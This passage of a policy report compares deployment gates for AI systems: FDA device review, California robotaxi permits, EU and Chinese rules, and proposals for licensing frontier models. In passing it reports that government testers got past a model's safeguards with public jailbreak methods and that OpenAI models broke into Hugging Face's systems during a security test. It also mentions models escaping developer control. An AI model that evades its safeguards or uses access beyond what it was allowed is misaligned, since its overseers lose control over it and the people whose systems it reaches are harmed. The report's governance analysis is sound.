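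| Premarket approval | High-risk | That it is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

The FDA can refuse an application on any of these routes. For a 510(k) clearance, it compares the new device's intended use, technology and test results with those of an existing device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The developer does not have to prove that either device makes patients healthier.

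Small losses in quality could add up over a chain of comparisons. If a tool for finding lung tumours can miss two more tumours per hundred than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, then after five generations the newest tool could miss ten more per hundred than the original. FDA reviewers might notice the decline, but the developer only has to match a device already on the market. Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices back to predecessors with no AI. One De Novo decision can also lead to many later clearances. Of the 40 decisions, 22 created categories in which the FDA later granted 181 clearances.

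Still, the 510(k) review is more than a formality. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from it under certain conditions. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reasons. For one type of software, the FDA had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The petition argued that radiologists would easily notice if a product got worse. The FDA replied that a doctor looking at a mammogram often cannot tell a real cancer from a false alarm without a biopsy.

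### Missing clinical evidence

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public files on 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. The files reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For 218 (24.1%), they recorded that no such study had been done, and for the rest they gave no information either way. Only 53 of the studies were clearly prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of analysing old records, and 12 of those assigned patients at random. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, so a hospital usually could not check from the files whether a device worked as well for women as for men.

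Even an accurate device may not help anyone, because doctors may ignore its alerts or it may find tumours that would never have caused harm. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or return to hospital. Of the devices authorised by December 2025, they could link 34 to registered trials, and three of those trials used such an outcome as their main measure.

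These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary left out. Windecker and colleagues had counted more prospective studies among fewer devices. But even ten times as many outcome trials would cover only about 2% of devices.

### Early recalls

A recall shows that somebody found a fault in a device and acted on it, which can mean fixing its software as well as removing it from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The event count overstates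 the number of separate faults, because one problem affecting several devices could be counted once for each device.

Lee and colleagues found that a device without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that big companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

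*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. Companies had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, which looks like a strong argument for requiring studies.

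Much of the gap disappears after adjusting for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap. Hardware made a bigger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone programs. The two recall studies are good evidence that many faults emerge soon after release, but they only weakly support the claim that a clinical study would have caught them.

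### Approving an update before it exists

The FDA reviews a specific version of a device, and significant changes generally require another application. Since 2022, American law has let a developer include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan lists the changes the developer expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

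Fibresolve is an AI tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developer had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and show that it did no worse than the old version in specific patient groups.

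A plan does not allow a developer to add new uses or switch to any model it chooses, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. Few developers had one at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

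The same method would suit a loan model that needs frequent retraining to keep up with drift. A regulator could approve monthly updates in advance if each new version made at most 38 errors on 1,000 fresh applications. The pass mark would have to be stricter than for a single test, as it would for a developer that keeps resubmitting a model.

### What the FDA loosened in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued guidance that lets more software reach the market without review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes two main changes, which the agency made without asking for public comment.

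Congress had exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, on condition that doctors can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. The FDA used to treat software that gave a patient's risk score, or a single recommendation instead of a list, as a medical device. It now says it will not enforce its requirements against some of these products. For example, a developer can sell a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review. A program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours still needs review. The FDA does not say where it draws the line between these two cases.

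The second change lets wearable devices such as watches estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker sells them purely for wellness and meets certain other conditions. In 2025, before this change, the agency sent the company WHOOP a warning letter for selling such a product.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores that nobody has properly validated are their main worry. Epic's first sepsis model, which reached hospitals without an FDA review, is a good reason to share it. (A sepsis alert would probably still need review under the new guidance, because doctors have to act on it quickly.)

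The FDA is also testing a later gate through a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts selected devices for chronic illness from certain requirements that normally apply before sale, while their makers collect data on real patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). The first is software from the glucose-monitor company Dexcom that helps screen for diabetes. The FDA (2026) plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. If the makers report honestly, the pilot could produce the evidence on patient outcomes that most cleared devices lack, but patients would meanwhile be using devices that the FDA has not finished evaluating.

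By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before and after sale.

### Driverless cars in the United States

Federal law requires American carmakers to certify that their own cars meet national safety standards for things like brakes and airbags. No official checks a car before it goes on sale, and none of the standards requires a test of whether software can drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, can investigate crashes and order recalls, but it acts after the cars are on the road.

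States can add their own approval requirements. In California, a company developing driverless cars needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to offer the cars for general use. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers.

The DMV tightened these rules on April 28, 2026, and opened them to heavy trucks. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. Companies now face stricter requirements for permits, reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use (Covington, 2026). Testing must still begin with a safety driver, according to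 Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Truck developers must also complete up to 500,000 test miles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

Half a million miles is enough to reveal poor driving but provides little evidence about serious accidents. It is about an eighth of the injury-free distance needed to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do, and a tiny fraction of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after it grants a permit.

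Under the new rules, police can cite a driverless car's manufacturer for traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. Local officials can declare an electronic no-go zone around a fire or crash. A company whose cars ignore one could have its permit suspended, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

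### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the clearest example of a company losing a regulator's permission. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. It then misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

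Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told the regulators about the dragging.

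On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped all its driverless operations in the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. It later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

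The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, without having to prove negligence in court. Any gate before release would probably have missed this fault, because it took an unusual sequence of events to expose it. But the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence, and a company that withheld it more skilfully might have kept its permits longer. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to send the full sensor record of any injury crash straight to the regulator.

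### The safety record since Cruise

Waymo, now the largest American robotaxi operator, reports about a twentieth as many serious crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims instead of crash reports, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Insurers have their own reasons to record claims carefully, so the two kinds of data support each other, though Waymo took part in both analyses.

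Cars with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents, including some that happened after a software update meant to prevent them. In California, a company needs new approval to operate its cars on new kinds of road or in new areas, but not for every software update. To catch a failed fix like Waymo's, a regulator would need to retest the cars for the fault that the update was meant to correct.

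### Type approval in Europe and the UK

Under EU type approval, a national authority must approve a model of vehicle before its maker can sell it, usually after an authorised laboratory has tested it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The EU extended type approval to fully driverless systems in 2022. The maker must explain its safety design, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on safety once the vehicles are in service. The authority can refuse or withdraw approval, and the maker needs its agreement for updates that affect what it approved. The original rules also limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, which in effect made the first approvals a trial.

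The EU rules suggest a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of driving. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require a hundred cars to drive day and night for about 34 years without a death. As in California, approval therefore depends mostly on whether officials find the maker's safety argument convincing.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government, after type approval, to separately authorise a vehicle as self-driving and name a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than a standard based on the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, but it is harder to measure because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone. The government planned to have the full system running in the second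 half of 2027 and to allow some passenger services earlier.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines high-risk AI by use. High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems used in areas such as lending, hiring, education and border control, or parts of products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets legal requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security.

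| System | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, hiring, education and most other standalone uses | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The developer, if it fully follows official EU standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |

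The loan model is in the first row, so its developer can approve it itself. The developer signs a declaration, puts the EU's CE mark on the product and enters it in a public database. National authorities can later demand the documents, order the model off the market and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. That threat may make developers careful, but the Act is not a deployment gate for most standalone systems, because nobody outside the company has to approve them first.

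Most of the outside bodies are private certifiers that a government has authorised, like the one that approved PIP's breast implants. Developers usually choose and pay their own certifier.

The Act also requires developers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which it sets no number, and to state their system's accuracy in its instructions. The loan developer could declare an error rate of 9% and argue that this was appropriate. The bank could still compare that figure with its own results and with what rival developers declare. For a fair comparison, the developers would need to count errors in the same way, which technical standards are supposed to ensure.

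Those standards are late. European standards bodies were originally due to finish them by April 2025, but the first one, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, the developer has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the delay as one reason the EU postponed the requirements.

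### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Garrigues. They moved the start to the dates in the table. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready. The Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, which let companies plan but mean the requirements could start before the standards are ready.

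A developer that lawfully sells one copy of its loan model before December 2, 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, as Orrick notes. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards. This is a bad incentive when a model drifts, because a developer whose model's error rate has risen to 6% might have to choose between repairing it and keeping the exemption.

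Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to an assessed system requires a new assessment unless the developer described the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception to the FDA's change plans but finds that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description, such as "periodic retraining to maintain performance", could cover almost any change.

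The Omnibus also made the Act narrower. Software that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery makers will mostly follow machinery safety law instead, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it by August 2028. The Omnibus lets more developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect discrimination, but it does not require anyone to look for bias in this way. American lenders do not have this option and usually have to guess applicants' race.

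Nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work, because no developer has had to comply with them.

### China's test for chatbots

Since August 2023, China has required approval for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The developer carries out a security assessment and submits it to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national office makes the final decision. The process is officially a "filing", but it works as a deployment gate because a company cannot launch unless the regulator accepts its filing. The rules do not cover a model that a bank uses only internally.

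The test is unusually specific. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks. They include inciting the overthrow of the state, promoting terrorism, discriminating against ethnic groups, revealing personal data and giving unreliable medical information. The developer writes its own questions and must meet these thresholds:

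| Test | Smallest question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last two tests work well together because the limit on wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing the refusal test by making its model refuse everything.

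The first test is weaker because it uses an average. The 2024 document requires as few as 50 questions on a risk such as ethnic discrimination, which is 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could answer all 50 unacceptably and still score above 90%, just as the loan model met the overall guarantee but failed group B. The developer also chooses the questions, although regulators run their own tests before approving a model. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

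After an important update, the developer must repeat the security assessment. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the list has grown since. The gate has not stopped the industry from growing, but its strictness is unclear because the regulator does not publish how many services it has turned down.

Critics object that the test enforces censorship. The test's first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", and a model can fail by giving an accurate answer about Chinese history. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, reporters found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The required "should answer" questions include China's political system and history, so a developer cannot just block those subjects. It has to train the model to discuss them in an acceptable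 way, which users may find harder to notice than a refusal.

The censorship results from what the Chinese government chose to measure, and the same kind of test could check whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. A numerical standard limits favouritism, but it doesn't prevent a government from setting a pass mark for obedience.

### What each gate catches and misses

| Gate | Who can refuse | What it is likely to catch | What it is likely to miss |
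|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | The FDA | Badly designed performance tests | Accurate devices that do not help patients; software the FDA does not review |
| California's permits | The DMV and, for paid rides, the Public Utilities Commission | Frequent driving errors, and dangerous faults once they have caused a crash | Rare faults before they hurt someone |
| European and British vehicle approval | A national authority | Weak safety designs and failures in standard tests | Situations that neither the maker nor the officials thought of |
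| EU AI Act | Nobody outside the company for most standalone systems; sometimes an outside body | Missing documents and, if authorities check, false declarations | A developer's honest but mistaken assessment; unchanged older systems |
| China's filing system | The internet regulator | Forbidden content and excessive refusals | A serious weakness on one subject; systems not open to the public |

None of these gates would necessarily stop a loan model that is wrong in 8% of cases. The FDA and the vehicle authorities do not regulate lending, China's rules do not cover internal use, and the EU lets the developer decide whether an 8% error rate is acceptable.

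The American gates have the best evidence behind them, much of it gathered after release. Recall records showed how soon medical AI tends to fail, and a crash exposed faults in Cruise's cars. California can act on such evidence quickly because a company must hold a valid permit for as long as it operates. The FDA can also order dangerous devices off the market, but its clearances do not expire. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data within a set time. This would be a sensible change for the FDA, and the EU could apply it to the older systems it has exempted.

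## Review of frontier models before release

California's officials know what a robotaxi is supposed to do, and they learn from crash reports when one fails. A frontier model is general-purpose, so it has no single task to check. A gate for such a model also has to address rare but enormous harms, such as those that could follow if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

Testing can't rule out harms like that. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon three million times, in different ways, and it refuses every time. By the formula for clean trials, they can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than one such request in a million. But attackers don't choose their requests at random. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the model may comply with that wording almost every time.

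Testers therefore tend to ask whether the model has the dangerous skill, and how long experts need to get past its safeguards. A low score for the skill is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw it out, because better instructions or software tools can bring out abilities that a simple test misses.

Some harm can also begin before release. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training ends, and developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still undergoing a security test.

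### A scheme based on aircraft certification

In 2024 Cole Salvador proposed a compulsory scheme based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computation, and it has four stages:

1. **Training authorisation.** The developer describes the model, its training schedule and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. Training cannot start until the regulator has verified the agreed safety and security measures and given permission.
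2. **Monitored training.** While training runs, the regulator and the developer draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. **Testing.** The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. **Deployment.** If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

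The regulator can refuse permission before training and again before deployment. The check before training matters most for theft and internal accidents, which a check only at release would miss. Very few companies can afford to train such models, so the scheme also avoids much of the staffing problem that Guha and colleagues raised about licensing AI in general.

Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. A developer could secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to deploy, or tests reliable enough to show that a model meets them. A threshold based on computation may also become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation.

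Certification on the FAA's timescale would also be too slow for frontier models. The agency estimates that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while leading AI developers release new models every few months. The FAA can also base its requirements on decades of crash investigations, but an AI regulator could get comparable evidence about biological weapons only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

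### Would an FDA for frontier AI work?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with medicines in 2024. They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

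- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a fixed substance for a stated condition, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** A trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.
- **The harms can spread.** A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, while a cyberattack or an epidemic also reaches people who never used the model.
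- **Many companies are involved.** Several may share the work on one model, as Tutt noted of other algorithms.

The uncertainty is the most serious of these problems, because a regulator that cannot estimate a risk will struggle to decide what evidence is enough. The spread of harm makes the FDA a poor template, but it strengthens the case for some gate, since neither the seller nor the buyer bears the full loss. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they want governments to learn from other forms of AI regulation and to improve testing methods.

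The FDA's review before human trials may suit AI better than its final decision on whether to approve a drug. A company must submit its plans to the FDA 30 days before it first tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. An AI regulator could get similar notice before a developer begins a large training run or gives its staff access to a new model.

### Constitutional limits and political leverage

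An American licensing scheme would almost certainly be challenged in court. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes that the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree but would not rule out regulation. The regulator would need proper legal authority, so a president probably could not create a compulsory gate by executive order alone. The law would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking that interest away.

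If courts did treat a model as speech, Salvador's scheme would be harder to defend than one in which the government has to show that a model is dangerous, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted advance review of films only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove its case there.

Developers also have reason to fear how officials would use the power to refuse a licence. Anthropic could still sell to most other customers after the Pentagon blacklisted it, but a developer without a compulsory licence could not legally sell to anyone. Regulators have no agreed number for the risk of a catastrophe, and officials could easily hide a political motive behind a judgement about that risk.

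### Early access for the US government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that national security agencies will use classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The government can share this access with "trusted partners" to help protect critical infrastructure.

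The framework is voluntary and creates no licence, compulsory test or veto. Developers decide when to release their models, so it isn't a deployment gate. It can still be useful without the power to stop a release. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a month's notice gives hospitals and banks time to repair some of them. WilmerHale expects that parts of the framework may later appear in government contracts, where refusing to take part could cost a developer sales.

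The order builds on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Anthropic still released it, which was probably reasonable because other models had similar weaknesses and this one was far less capable than today's. But CAISI could not have stopped the release if it had disagreed.

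Developers sometimes act on what CAISI finds. In 2025 its staff discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A flaw of this kind is easy to agree on and takes little work to fix. Voluntary testing is much less likely to succeed when the only remedy is to delay a valuable product.

### The White House Accord

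Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) They promised technical safety controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until a meeting in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by then.

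The pledges are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Each company sets its own minimum standards. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can also release a model while an audit is still under way.

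The auditors' qualifications are another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because an auditor that a company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the factory auditors in Gujarat. The accord is only a promise for now, but the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

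### California, New York and Illinois

State laws on frontier models mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic supported it partly because it relied on disclosure instead of the technical requirements in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have been a full deployment gate because the developer would have made the first judgement about the risk.

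New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

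None of the three laws requires a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model. Incident reports may prevent a second accident, and a published framework gives outsiders a standard for judging the company. But a developer that truthfully discloses weak safeguards can still release its model.

Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* mentions accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside tests of models as possible next steps for states. A Massachusetts proposal would require independent evaluations for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

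### Developers' own release thresholds

Several developers have promised not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until they have suitable safeguards. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security and stronger filters because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

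These policies set a criterion and call for evidence, but the developer decides whether its own model passes and can rewrite the criterion. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would delay development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

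In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" and has always paid too little attention to the harm current systems do. Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but it is also one of the best arguments for a compulsory gate, because a developer that must wait loses less ground if rivals under the same law must wait too.

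### Mythos and other restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It limited the release so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

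This is probably the clearest case of a developer restricting a frontier model because of test results. But Anthropic's report on the model says that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Managers made a separate judgement, which outsiders could not have predicted from the published thresholds or enforced. Commercial motives may also have contributed, since a large model is expensive to run and a restricted release attracts attention.

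Developers also made the decision themselves in most other cases. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 it postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, explaining that it could not take the weights back once they were out. It released the model the following month.

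A regulator did delay one launch over privacy concerns. In June 2023 Google postponed the European Union launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection authority complained that it had received too little information. Google released Bard there a month later with additional privacy measures. The authority had no system for approving chatbots, but its power to enforce data protection law after a launch was enough to make Google wait.

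### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two proposed federal laws would let the US government stop a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the main AI safety bill before Congress. The other is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
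| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence to assess the very largest developers | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence |
| Evaluations | At least every six months for the very largest developers | Every 180 days |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
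| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State rules on frontier safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |

PRIA's bill summary, *FRONTIER Act*, describes the act's thresholds and evaluation schedule. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes those in the Anthropic draft.

Both proposals would let a developer release its model without approval, so they are closer to an emergency brake than a deployment gate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act even before release by suspending training or internal use, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of risk. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could demand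 a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators.

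Requiring a judge to find that a risk is "imminent" sets a demanding test for rare disasters. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost a developer and its users $1 billion, and would prevent a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the catastrophe's probability without it is above 0.5%, but a judge may well refuse to act on a probability of 2%. The Secretary of Commerce would face a similar test under the FRONTIER Act, but could act first and argue about it afterwards.

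Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warns that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was real, but the wording favours the developer. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on company security and models that escape control.

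Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company has promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Its preference for a judge is understandable after its dispute with the Pentagon, and a judge would make political misuse of the law harder.

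The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has weaknesses. It defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By this standard, a model worth $500 billion to society could carry a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be only $100 billion. The people who benefited from the model might not be the ones harmed. PRIA also reports that licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

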